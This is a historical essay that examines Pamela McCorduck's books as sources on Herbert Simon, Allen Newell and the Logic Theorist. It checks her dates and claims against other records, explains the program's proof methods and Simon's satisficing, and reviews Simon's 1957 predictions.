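# Pamela McCorduck's portrait of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon

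## McCorduck, her two books and the Pittsburgh she described

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was a novelist and English teacher who wrote the first modern history of artificial intelligence (AI), *Machines Who Think* (1979). AI is the attempt to make computers do things that would count as intelligent if people did them. She covered the same history again in a memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019). Both books give a prominent place to two of AI's founders, Herbert Simon (1916–2001) and Allen Newell (1927–1992), who worked together for decades at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. McCorduck lived in the same neighborhood as both men in the 1970s.

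Simon came from Milwaukee and earned his degrees at the University of Chicago. He moved to Pittsburgh in 1949 and stayed for the rest of his life. He published on city administration, political science, mathematical economics, psychology and computing, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1978 for his work on how people in organizations make decisions.

Newell grew up in San Francisco and spent a year studying mathematics at Princeton, where he learned that he wanted to do experiments as well as theory. He left for the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, and joined a group working on Air Force logistics. The work was part of operations research, a field that grew out of the Second World War and uses mathematics to improve military and business decisions. He also had to simulate the radar screens of air traffic controllers. According to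 the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, he and a RAND programmer, Cliff Shaw, made an IBM calculator produce successive displays from real flight patterns, which gave them early practice in using a computing machine for more than arithmetic. Simon met Newell early in 1952. In a memoir of Newell published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Simon attributed their quick rapport to a shared interest in heuristic, "the art of guided search."

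Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. It belongs to an approach that later writers call symbol processing, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. A symbol here is anything inside the machine that stands for something else, such as a pen or a logical formula. A computer can store, copy, compare and erase symbols. Simon and Newell held that the brain does much the same, and that a program could therefore serve as a working model of part of a mind. Other researchers started from simulated nerve cells and hoped that intelligence would develop through learning.

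McCorduck's background was in literature. She was born in Liverpool in October 1940, during German bombing, according to The New York Times' *Pamela McCorduck, Historian of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 80* (2021), and left for the United States at six. While studying English at Berkeley, she worked as a typist for the business school. She saw Simon's name on the reading lists for municipal administration, the theory of the firm and AI, and concluded that business must be the thinnest of academic fields if one man had contributed to so many of its textbooks.

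Two of Simon's former doctoral students, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, were teaching at Berkeley, and in the autumn of 1960 Feigenbaum offered her a job on *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection of the main AI papers to date. She tracked the papers down in small science and engineering libraries, then cut, pasted and typed. The editors wanted results and no speculation. They preferred programs that modeled human reasoning to the work on simulated nerve cells, whose results they thought "barely discernible." So McCorduck got her first education in the field from Simon's students, with their preferences built in. (Simon himself, as consulting editor to the publisher Prentice-Hall, advised against taking the book because he thought it would not sell.)

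In 1965 McCorduck became Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford. There she watched a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try out Doctor, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Although Yershov knew he was typing to a machine, he began telling it his worries about his family. She wrote that AI stopped being an amusing abstraction for her that afternoon. She then studied writing at Columbia University, published two novels and taught English at a community college in Seattle. In 1971 Carnegie Mellon hired her husband, Joseph Traub, to head its computer science department, and the couple moved to Pittsburgh.

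Her own post was in the English department of the University of Pittsburgh, as both her memoir and Carnegie Mellon's obituary, Aupperlee's *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (2021), confirm. The blog post *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021) mistakenly says she taught English at Carnegie Mellon. The error matters a little for reading her, because she was close to the researchers she wrote about as the wife of their department head, not as a colleague.

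### How she made *Machines Who Think*

McCorduck and Traub spent the summer of 1973 at Stanford. She had finished a novel and wanted a new project. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave AI its name, had just come through an emergency landing in Alaska in his small plane, and she thought the AI people would make good characters. Then she thought of writing their history instead. She tried the idea on Traub on July 4 and on Feigenbaum five days later. Feigenbaum told her to go easy on detailed analysis and concentrate on "the genealogy of ideas and the personalities involved." Over a four-hour lunch, McCarthy objected that it was too early for a history because the major ideas had not emerged yet, but then agreed to cooperate. In the foreword to the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck put the Alaska landing in 1974. Her memoir's date of 1973 is probably right, since she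 worked from her journals and could give the sequence almost day by day.

She had no training as a historian of science and meant the book for general readers. A private foundation paid the costs, and she recorded interviews with the researchers, asking what they thought they were doing. She interviewed Feigenbaum first, then Simon, Newell and McCarthy, as well as Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most of them were in the middle of their careers, and McCorduck later valued the tapes because the answers were "spontaneous, provisional." Aupperlee records that she gave the transcripts and her research files to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, so later historians can compare what the researchers told her with what she printed.

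McCorduck described herself as agnostic about AI when she began. She could not judge its scientific importance, but she gave the benefit of the doubt to the researchers, whom she found more intellectually exciting than anyone else she had met. She also wrote that she shared their optimism, expected AI to arrive eventually, and thought that pursuing more intelligence was like pursuing more virtue. She was unsure what the programs of the day amounted to, but had few doubts that success would be welcome.

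In the opening chapter McCorduck set out the book's thesis that twentieth-century AI was the latest and most successful attempt in a long Western tradition of trying to make minds, in stories and in workshops. Her examples run from the mechanical attendants of Hephaestus, the smith of the Greek gods, through the talking brass heads of medieval legend to Frankenstein's monster. On page 29, in a passage a reviewer later quoted, she wrote that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems" and called it the "scientific apotheosis" of a cultural tradition.

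The thesis explains why AI fascinates and alarms people better than it explains where the Logic Theorist came from. The stories certainly exist, but McCorduck herself reports some evidence that they didn't move anyone to write a program. Newell told her that neither Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating engines, nor Alan Turing, the British logician who proposed a test for machine intelligence in 1950, had influenced him and Simon. He knew little about either man's efforts in that direction. McCorduck reports that he thought it was obvious what needed doing.

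McCorduck also explained the fascination and the alarm by contrasting two attitudes. The "Hellenic" one welcomes thinking machines, as Homer's gods welcomed the golden tripods that served them at banquets. The "Hebraic" one finds them wicked or blasphemous, in the spirit of the commandment against graven images, and McCorduck traced it through the golem of Prague and *Frankenstein*. She had taken the terms from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, a book from her freshman year, and for years forgot that she had borrowed them. The contrast works well for sorting literature but is riskier for sorting arguments, because someone who thinks a research program will fail on technical grounds doesn't clearly fit either attitude. McCorduck partly allowed for this problem. In her chapter on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's most persistent early critic, she presented him as so committed to his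 view that he found only what he expected to find, and added that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

Newell, Shaw and Simon have a chapter to themselves near the center of the book. In it, McCorduck credited them with setting the tone for the next decade of research, and thought their influence on computing and psychology was so pervasive that people had stopped noticing it.

### The later edition and the memoir

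The first edition stayed in print for nearly twenty years, according to the publisher's text that dusan (2016) posted on the website Monoskop. Simon wanted it back in print, and a few months before he died he wrote to McCorduck that more machines were thinking every day and that "every one of them would want to buy a copy." In the 2004 edition, McCorduck kept the 1979 history and added a foreword, two timelines and a 30,000-word afterword on what had happened in the field since.

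McCorduck had left Pittsburgh in 1979, when Traub went to Columbia to start a computer science department. She taught creative writing there and spent her last years in California, as WIAReport's *In Memoriam* records. By 2019 Simon and Newell were long dead. Unlike her earlier history of AI, her memoir left the technical story to other books and dealt with people, friendships and quarrels. She promised to say enough about herself for readers to "assess your narrator." She also revised the earlier history in places, conceding, for instance, that a new account of AI would have to correct hers by crediting Margaret Masterman, who founded a language-research unit in Cambridge, England, in 1955 and pioneered work on machine translation.

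The memoir combines dated journal entries from the 1970s, copied from notebooks now in Carnegie Mellon's library, with recollections from forty or more years later, in which conversations are written out as if from a transcript. The entries deserve more trust, at least as a record of what McCorduck saw and thought at the time.

### Work and talk in Pittsburgh

Traub took over a once-great department that had just lost several of its stars. McCorduck called it "close to subcritical." Traub recruited new faculty and redesigned the doctoral program, with Newell as his main adviser. Newell told him much later that the remaining senior professors had privately agreed to give him a year, and would have felt free to leave if he failed.

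Everybody worked seven days a week. McCorduck said this was because they were absorbed in the work and there was nothing else to do in a Pittsburgh winter. Traub and H. T. Kung, a graduate student who had come with him from Seattle, yelled at each other and snatched the chalk from each other's hands while proving theorems.

Outside the campus, the steel industry was beginning to collapse. People thought the slowdown of the early 1970s was temporary, and McCorduck's male students could still earn nearly as much in a summer at the mills as she earned in nine months of teaching. She described slag heaps, rusting industrial buildings and vacant storefronts downtown. She called Carnegie Mellon, which hoped to bring the city into the age of computing, "a verdant island of the future in a vast dead sea of the past." McCorduck was not a neutral witness. She had grown up partly in the San Francisco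 Bay Area, knew nobody in Pittsburgh during her first winter, and never stopped wanting to leave. In her 1977 journal, she wrote that the life of the mind becomes "deadly intense" in the provinces, where people make up for their distance from the cultural capitals by attacking the great questions ferociously.

Newell had no patience with people who wanted to live elsewhere. He called California "Lotusland" and said that anyone who moved there was "only interested in getting a suntan." The remark was aimed at Traub and McCorduck, because the University of California San Diego was trying to hire Traub at the time and McCorduck badly wanted to go. Traub turned the offer down. Newell evidently did not object to working in California, since he spent the summer of 1977 in Palo Alto as a consultant to Xerox's research center.

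Simon had his own reason for staying in Pittsburgh while more glamorous universities kept trying to recruit him. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), which McCorduck quotes, he admitted to being very competitive and said he wanted to win "without conspicuous social support, whether from family or university," because only then would it be clear that he had won fairly. McCorduck found this belief perplexing. It also somewhat understates the support he had. She counted Carnegie Mellon as already one of the world's three great centers of AI research in the mid-1960s, alongside Stanford and MIT, so for much of his career Simon had a considerable institution behind him, though he could fairly say he had helped to make it one.

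The Squirrel Hill Sages began when McCorduck complained to Simon, who often stopped at her house on his walk home, that her students were discussing the meaning of life while her colleagues in the English department squabbled over the photocopying budget. Simon described a Sunday salon that he and his wife, Dorothea, had run in Chicago, and advised her to settle on a topic in advance. He and McCorduck worked out the rules by letter over the summer of 1976. The group would have eight members and would meet after dinner, so that nobody had to play host. If the first evening went well, they would meet once a month. The members were McCorduck and Traub, the Simons, Allen and Noël Newell, and the novelist Mark Harris and his wife, Josephine, a journalist. All lived in the Squirrel Hill neighborhood.

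Two evenings ran well past the usual ten o'clock finish. The first, in November 1976, was on *arete*, the Greek idea of excellence, and McCorduck wrote about it in her journal the next day. Several members had prepared. Dorothea Simon had traced the word through one of St. Paul's letters. Newell quoted Plato's *Meno*, and Herbert Simon objected that the dialogue came too late to show the original, warlike sense. The group decided that excellence requires both self-knowledge and recognition from others, and that it implies ranking people against one another. Noël Newell pointed out that this notion was competitive and masculine, and McCorduck noted that the men did most of the talking. Newell said that decathlon winners didn't excite him. He admired the winners of single events, except for pole vaulters, whose success was "only a matter of better technology." The others howled, because Newell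 himself worked in computing.

The other long evening was about criticism. Nearly everyone in the room had published something and seen reviewers attack it. Simon distinguished the critic who explains a work and judges it tentatively, with respect for the effort behind it, from the critic who has an agenda and uses the work as its "innocent victim." McCorduck asked him whom he wrote for. After some coaxing, he admitted that one of the readers he wrote for was Aristotle. This account has no journal date, so the wording is best taken as her memory of how he talked. She recalled that the Sages met for perhaps two years, until she and Traub left the city.

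### Newell and Simon as she drew them

McCorduck thought Newell "probably the purest scientist" she had ever met. He had one question, how the human mind works, and he honored work above everything else. People who suspected that life might hold more than work came away from him feeling slightly ashamed. McCorduck saw a streak of puritanism in this, close to self-righteousness. She also described him as a big, shambling man with an easy grin who stopped in corridors to talk to graduate students and knew how to listen in meetings. His highest ordinary praise was "That's not entirely ridiculous." Newell was wary of her at first, but she believed he softened once Traub had decided to stay and he saw that she was a serious interviewer.

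Newell's gentler side shows in "Fairy Tales," a talk he gave at a dinner in September 1976 when Carnegie Mellon awarded him a named professorship. He said that children learn from fairy tales how to cope with trials and dangers, and that with computing everyone is like a child facing an unknown future. He called the computer "the technology of enchantment" because computing applies knowledge to action in pursuit of a goal. He described an algorithm as frozen action that a machine can thaw when someone needs it. Because computers were becoming smaller, faster, cheaper and more reliable at the same time, people would be able to put intelligent behavior into every corner of the world. But the hero of a fairy tale has to come through an ordeal first, and Newell warned that people would have to grow wiser to earn the prize. McCorduck loved the talk, and over the years she returned to that warning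 when computing brought serious social problems. It probably appealed to her, as the writer of *Machines Who Think*, that a leading scientist was presenting his field as the continuation of an old story.

Newell's last project, Soar, was both a computer program and a theory of the mind. Psychologists had separate theories of memory, learning and problem solving, and Newell wanted one set of mechanisms to cover them all. With his students he built a program in which a few basic elements combine to produce new abilities, so nobody has to write a new module for each one. When the program lacks the knowledge it needs, it searches for it and can store the result for next time. Newell presented the work in his William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987 and insisted that he meant it as a scientific model. Treating the computer as a mere metaphor, he said, was a way "to keep the mind safe from analysis."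 Soar was unfinished when he died, and other researchers carried it on. McCorduck called it an ancestor, "in many prescient ways," of programs such as Google Brain and AlphaZero. This is too generous, because those systems rely on artificial neural networks that learn from large numbers of examples or games, an approach Newell and Simon had chosen not to follow.

McCorduck describes Simon as interested in everything. He read professional papers in some twenty languages, played the piano, and had read all of Proust twice in French. He gave up serious painting only because he feared it would take time from his research. His face at rest looked grim, almost truculent, but loud laughter often interrupts the interview tapes. He was shy and hated small talk, but he could be very funny about his colleagues. He loved the arts but, if the physicist Murray Gell-Mann was telling the truth, not the people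 who taught them. Gell-Mann swore to McCorduck that he had kept a note asking for help to "stamp out the humanities," which Simon had passed to him at a meeting of presidential science advisers.

Newell was severe mostly in that he held a standard other people felt they had failed to meet, while Simon liked an open fight. McCorduck watched Simon debate opponents of AI and agreed with his side, but she would not have wanted to face what she called his "weed-whacker rhetoric." She wrote that he had many affectionate friends and "an abundance of bitter lifelong enemies."

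## Bounded rationality and the Logic Theorist in her account

McCorduck found the same question in all of Simon's fields, from city administration to computing, of how people make rational choices. *Herbert Simon*, the chapter about him in her memoir, begins with his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, which grew out of his doctoral dissertation. The prevailing view in business and economics was that a fully rational person considers every alternative, works out the consequences of each and compares them. Simon thought no one could do this, because people have limited time and information, and someone in an organization sees only what is visible from their position. He called choice within such limits bounded rationality. McCorduck took his side without reservation and wrote that classical economists "kept pretending" that people choose with complete knowledge. Many economists would reply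 that they assumed complete knowledge as a simplification and didn't believe people had it.

McCorduck explains what limits a chooser, but not how someone with those limits decides. Simon's answer was satisficing, in which the chooser looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets their aspiration level, the lowest value they will accept.

Suppose there are 100 options and each has a 0.2 probability of being acceptable, independently of the others. A chooser who takes the first acceptable option inspects 1/0.2 = 5 of them on average, while one who insists on the best has to inspect all 100. The loss in quality can be small. If values range evenly from 0 to 1, a probability of 0.2 means an aspiration level of 0.8, so the first acceptable option is worth 0.9 on average, compared with about 0.99 for the best of 100. But the rule saves effort only while the aspiration level is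 reasonable. At a level of 0.99, the chance that none of the 100 options is good enough is more than one in three.

Simon pictured choice as a walk through a maze by someone who can't go back, sees only a little way ahead and often has vague goals that take shape during the search. He published a mathematical version in 1956 and then turned it into his only short story, "The Apple," which he reprinted in *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms connected by one-way glass doors, through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. When he is hungry, he walks until he finds a table with food, which takes about three hours a day. Then he refuses a good meal because the bread is rye and he wants white. As his tastes multiply, he keeps a notebook, awards himself points for favorite foods and plans menus he could reach only by going without meals for a week.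 His scores fall and he loses weight. After a collapse he gives up planning, and when he starts to choose again, he raises his aims after a success and lowers them after a failure.

McCorduck wrote that the story shows the downside of pursuing preferences, and she found Hugo's isolation chilling. She left out his recovery, the part closest to Simon's theory. Hugo can live with his tastes once his aspiration level adjusts to what the castle offers.

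She also got the 1956 paper's title wrong, calling it "Rational Choice and the Structure of Behavior" when the last word should be "Environment." The difference matters because Simon argued that a creature with modest powers can manage well if its surroundings suit its methods. Hugo never starves because there are enough tables and he can see some of them in advance. McCorduck did understand the idea, since elsewhere in the memoir she retold Simon's example of an ant whose winding path reflects the roughness of the ground rather than a complicated plan.

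Simon hoped to find the same model in the stories of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, and asked to meet him in Buenos Aires in 1970. Borges told him that "The Library of Babel" had come from nine unhappy years working in a small public library, and denied starting from an abstraction. McCorduck took the episode as Simon's acceptance that artists and scientists work from different impulses.

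### From choosing to computing

McCorduck wrote that by 1954 Simon had decided that the best way to understand human problem-solving, with all its errors, was to simulate it on a computer. Simon's autobiography gives more detail. He taught himself to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and he and Newell discussed simulating thought while driving to an Air Force exercise. Newell then designed a chess program and published the design in 1955. No player can examine every line of play, so the program was to select moves by rules of thumb and settle for one that reached an aspiration value. Satisficing was therefore part of the two men's computing work before the Logic Theorist existed.

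The historian Ekaterina Babintseva also connects the program to Simon's earlier work on organizations. She told Popular Science that the Logic Theorist really imitated "bureaucratic intelligence." This supports McCorduck's view that a single theme ran through Simon's career, but it fits less well with McCorduck's description of the program as a model of how an individual thinks.

The researchers soon put chess aside. In January 1956, Simon told the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that chess relied too heavily on the eye, and that perception was the hardest part of thinking to simulate. Geometry had the same drawback because of its diagrams. Symbolic logic needed no diagrams, and Simon had *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13) on his bookshelf. In it, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

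### How the program found a proof

The theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia* concern statements built from "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). The program started with five axioms and a definition of p→q as ¬p∨q. To prove a theorem, it first tried substitution, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the new one by replacing letters with other expressions.

If substitution failed, the program worked backward from the goal. One method used the rule of detachment, which says that B follows from A and A→B. The program looked for a known theorem A→B whose second part matched the goal, then tried to prove A. Another method, chaining, used the fact that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. To prove A→C, the program could take a known theorem A→B and try to prove B→C, or take a known B→C and try to prove A→B. Working backward cut down the search, because substitution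 can turn the axioms into endlessly many theorems, almost all of them useless for the problem at hand.

Theorem 2.01, (p→¬p)→¬p, holds that a statement is false if it implies its own denial. The proof is short:

1. Take the axiom (A∨A)→A.
2. Put ¬p for A, which gives (¬p∨¬p)→¬p.
3. By the definition of implication, ¬p∨¬p is the same as p→¬p. Rewriting it gives (p→¬p)→¬p.

The Logic Theorist is itself a satisficer. It stops at the first proof it finds, even if a shorter one exists, or when it reaches its limit on effort.

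McCorduck singled out the Logic Theorist's ability to learn and to recombine its knowledge into something new. The claim about learning is fair in a limited sense, since the program stored each theorem it proved and could use it later. In 1957 its creators also got better results by having it record which theorems had helped with which methods. Her claim that the program could widen its search "well beyond human capacities" is weaker, as is her comparison of it with the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, because Newell and Simon were trying to keep the search small. Simon reported that the program did better with a short list of important theorems than with every earlier theorem in *Principia Mathematica*.

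### The "thinking machine" and its dates

McCorduck's best-known story about the program comes from Feigenbaum, who had been a college senior taking a graduate course from Simon. He told her that Simon came into the classroom in January 1956 and said, "Over Christmas, Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The students looked blank. When they asked what he meant by a machine, Simon put some IBM 701 manuals on the table and told the students to read them at home.

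McCorduck repeated the remark to Simon, who laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" In his autobiography he credited the story to Feigenbaum and added that, if he did say it, he should have mentioned Shaw. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the remark as fact and cites Simon's autobiography, so its version also rests on Feigenbaum's memory of a class nearly twenty years before the interview. Simon may well have said something like it, but the exact words are uncertain.

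That January, Simon and Newell had a procedure on paper. Simon's earliest written note on it, dated November 15, 1955, analyzes the proof of theorem 2.15. On December 15 he produced a first proof by following the program's rules by hand, and he always celebrated that date as the birthday of heuristic problem solving by computer. By January 3 he had proved about 25 theorems the same way. Simon took his dates for that autumn from a memorandum he wrote in July 1957, so they don't depend on what he remembered in old age.

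McCorduck described the family's performance of the program as part of the December breakthrough, and wrote that it showed the researchers their program could work. Simon dated it to an evening in January 1956, at Carnegie's business school. He and Newell gave index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person acted as a subroutine or part of the program's memory, and did something only when the routine above called for it. January is the better date, since it comes from the man who organized the evening and fits his order of events. By his account, the performance was a demonstration, because he already knew the procedure worked from proofs he had worked by hand.

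McCorduck also wrote that Newell and Simon came to the 1956 summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College with "an actual working program," which overstates what they had. On July 12, 1956, RAND issued their description of the program, *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956). According to its abstract, they were concerned with specifying the system "rather than its realization in a computer." Simon recalled that he and Newell handed out a description at Dartmouth and showed "early debugging outputs." Some of the code was evidently running, but it did not yet amount to a program that proves theorems. Trenchard More also came with more than ideas. He brought a flow diagram for a different theorem prover, which he had tested by hand.

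The confusion persists in *Executable Archaeology*, where Shrager (2026) writes in the introduction that Newell and Simon brought Dartmouth "a system that actually ran," but in the historical section that the program was not yet running on a machine. Simon himself contributed to the confusion. In one chapter of his autobiography he claimed that the team had created the Logic Theorist by the end of 1955, and in the next he explained how much work remained.

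He dated the first complete proof by machine to August 9, 1956, when RAND's computer, JOHNNIAC, proved theorem 2.01. On October 2 of that year he wrote to Russell that JOHNNIAC had produced its first proof about two months earlier, which supports the date. Shrager's alternative of late 1956 and early 1957 is therefore too late for the first proof, though it may fit the longer series of runs that followed.

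Newell and Simon had a working program by September, when the Institute of Radio Engineers met at MIT. McCarthy planned to report there on everyone's work from Dartmouth. Newell and Simon objected, and after a long walk with the session's chairman they won the right to present their own work. McCorduck thought they deserved the credit, and the record supports her about that meeting.

### Results and reception

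The program, running on JOHNNIAC, attempted the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 and proved 38. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14. Shrager says that Newell and Simon had expected from their hand simulations that it would prove all sixty or so theorems in the chapter.

The Logic Theorist's most admired result was a shorter proof of theorem 2.85, [(p∨q)→(p∨r)]→[p∨(q→r)]. The machine found it in less than five minutes. By an axiom, q implies p∨q, so if p∨q implies p∨r, then q also implies p∨r. The definition of implication turns q→(p∨r) into ¬q∨(p∨r), and reordering the terms gives p∨(¬q∨r), which is p∨(q→r).

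Simon sent the proof to Russell in September 1957. Russell replied that he was delighted by this example of "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me." He had already joked, after Simon's first letter, that he and Whitehead had wasted ten years doing *Principia* by hand. McCorduck accurately describes his response as good-humored.

McCorduck is less reliable on the response of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which she wrote refused to publish any article with a computer program as coauthor. The Logic Theorist was listed as an author, but according to Simon, the editor, Stephen Kleene, rejected the paper because the methods of *Principia* were out of date, so a new proof within that system was not a new result. McCorduck's version makes the journal look prejudiced against machines, when Kleene had a reasonable mathematical objection.

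Other logicians soon wrote faster theorem provers and called the Logic Theorist primitive. McCorduck answered, as Simon did, that they had missed the point, because he and Newell wanted to simulate human thinking, not prove theorems as fast as possible. That answers the complaint about speed, but it means the program has to be judged by how closely it resembles human thought, and there critics had a stronger case. Popular Science reports that some of them saw only precise trial and error, without the guesswork and shortcuts that people use. Communications of the ACM adds that the techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them in their next program, the General Problem Solver. McCorduck partly conceded this, writing that the emphasis on reasoning would mislead AI researchers.

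McCorduck was more indulgent toward Simon and Newell's largest claim. Simon wrote that the Logic Theorist had solved the mind-body problem by showing how a system made of matter could have the properties of mind, and she repeated this with apparent approval. The program did show that a physical device can carry out steps of reasoning, but it did not explain why human thinking comes with conscious experience, which many philosophers regard as the hardest part of the problem.

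### Running the program again

Shrager, who studied under both Newell and Simon in the 1980s, has got a version of the Logic Theorist running again. He took the code from Stefferud (1963), *The Logic Theory Machine*, a RAND report that contains a version of the program rewritten for teaching. Shrager wrote new software to run the old code and left more than 99% of that code unchanged. He set a limit of 20,000 machine cycles for each theorem, after which the program could finish its current subproblem but not begin a new one. The program proved 16 of 23 theorems, all in a few seconds on a laptop.

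The program took 5,579 cycles to prove theorem 2.01. Shrager attributes the final step of the proof to the fact that p implies p∨p, but the definition of implication permits it. The program failed on 2.15, the theorem Simon had studied in his first note. Its proof of theorem 4.25 used a result it had proved earlier in the same run, which supports McCorduck's point about learning.

The revival shows that the published code works, but it is weaker evidence about what happened on JOHNNIAC. Stefferud had added a new method for replacing parts of expressions, and Shrager's program used a replacement of this kind to prove 2.01. Shrager's success rate also cannot confirm the original 38 out of 52, because he ran a different selection of theorems. He describes all 23 as coming from chapter 2, but seven have numbers from chapters 3 and 4. The program proved 13 of the 16 from chapter 2. Theorem 2.85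 was not on his list.

### Shaw's part, and the title of first AI program

McCorduck introduced Shaw as a longtime collaborator and quoted Newell's remark that he was "not just a programmer" but a real computer scientist, in a sense that neither Newell nor Simon was. She also described the late-night long-distance calls between Pittsburgh and Santa Monica. But she presented Shaw as executing the team's ideas on JOHNNIAC, and she usually credited Newell and Simon alone when she summed up the achievement.

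Simon credited Shaw with a larger part. He worked out most of the program's proof strategy on paper himself, while Newell and Shaw took the lead on the programming language it needed. Because nobody could predict how much memory a proof would use, or for what, they stored each item with the address of the next one, so that the program could lengthen or rearrange a list by changing a few addresses. This technique, list processing, became standard in AI, and McCarthy built on it in his language Lisp. Simon called the whole product "joint and inseparable," and was embarrassed that Shaw did not share the 1975 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with him and Newell.

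Shaw told McCorduck in an interview that the hardest errors to find came late, after the program had stopped crashing. By then its behavior looked reasonable, and the team could not tell whether a strange result was a mistake or a legitimate consequence of the program's rules. Shrager had the same difficulty some seventy years later and overcame it with the help of two AI systems, Gemini and Claude, and a set of punched cards from 1962.

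McCorduck called the Logic Theorist the first working AI program. Its strongest rival is Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which Shrager notes existed a couple of years earlier, also used heuristics and learned by playing against itself. He distinguishes them by their aims, since Samuel wanted a program that played checkers, while Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model human thought. That distinction supports the narrower claim that the Logic Theorist was the first program to simulate human reasoning on complex problems, which historians of science accept, according to Popular Science. It doesn't support McCorduck's broader claim, because Samuel's program also counts as AI in the usual sense and came first.

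## Simon's predictions and what both men expected of machines

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave the banquet talk at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He told the audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Operations research had therefore been more use to the clerk who schedules production than to the vice-president. Most decisions that executives make are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for the right words. Simon thought that heuristic programs such as the Logic Theorist would let computers work on these problems too, and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

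1. A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or descriptions in words of what such programs are like.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the fourth prediction without its last few words. Without them, any "qualitative statements" would satisfy it, so almost every theory in psychology would count.

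McCorduck credited the predictions to Simon alone, and he did say "I" when he made them. But Simon and Newell published the talk under both names, as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and called its content a joint product. They joked, quoting Genesis, that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's.

Simon had some evidence for each forecast, though he warned that successful programs were "still very few." Several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. The Logic Theorist found proofs, and he and Newell were also using it to predict how people solve problems. At the University of Illinois, a computer called ILLIAC composed music using what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and a judge he trusted found the result aesthetically interesting. Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create." His boldest claim, which had no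 deadline, was that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

### Bellman's objection

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, replied in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) offered forecasters a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The joke seems to be that a prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong, while someone who predicts that it will happen can always ask for more time. Simon and Newell had given up that option by setting a limit of ten years.

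Bellman also objected to Simon and Newell's vocabulary. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining carefully what the words mean for a machine. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people use them about human behavior.

This bold answer left Bellman's question open. The Logic Theorist learned by storing theorems it had proved, and Bellman could fairly have asked whether that is what people mean when they say a student has learned logic. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later raised the same objection to *The Fifth Generation* (1983), McCorduck and Feigenbaum's book about Japan's plan for intelligent computers. The reviewer wrote that the Japanese had little left to do by the standards Simon and Newell evidently held in the 1950s,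 but that the project had very little chance of full success if "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In her memoir McCorduck added another forecast to the four, Simon's "flat 1965 assertion" that within twenty years a machine would do any job a human could. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, dates the claim to 1960. (The later date probably comes from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which reprinted the essay.)

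Simon wrote that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do," but he expected people to keep some of that work. He thought employers would follow comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks in which their lead over people was greatest and leaving people those in which it was smallest. People would still do some rough manual work, operate earth-moving equipment, solve some kinds of problems and provide face-to-face services. McCorduck's paraphrase omits this qualification, so Simon seems to have expected human work to disappear by 1985. Even so, his claim about capability was badly wrong in 1985, and it is still wrong in late 2026 because machines cannot yet do all the physical work that people do.

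McCorduck was hard on these forecasts. In *Herbert Simon* she wrote that he had explained, for *Machines Who Think*, why the 1957 predictions failed, but "not entirely convincingly," and she asked what had impelled him to "such farfetched stuff." She then turned to his competitiveness, which is at best a partial answer. She and Feigenbaum had given a better one in *The Fifth Generation*, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. The first AI researchers believed that a few great principles governed all intelligent behavior, and that they could find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. For someone who believed that, the four predictions were nearly a single prediction, since success at chess would lead to much of the rest.

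Simon never gave up his four predictions. When a philosopher emailed him to ask for the source of the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology." He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that some people never seem to learn.

### How the predictions came out

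At the end of 1967 no computer was close to the world chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) points out that the match was not for an official championship, but most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player. By 2026 computers had been stronger than every human player for many years, so the forecast has come true in substance.

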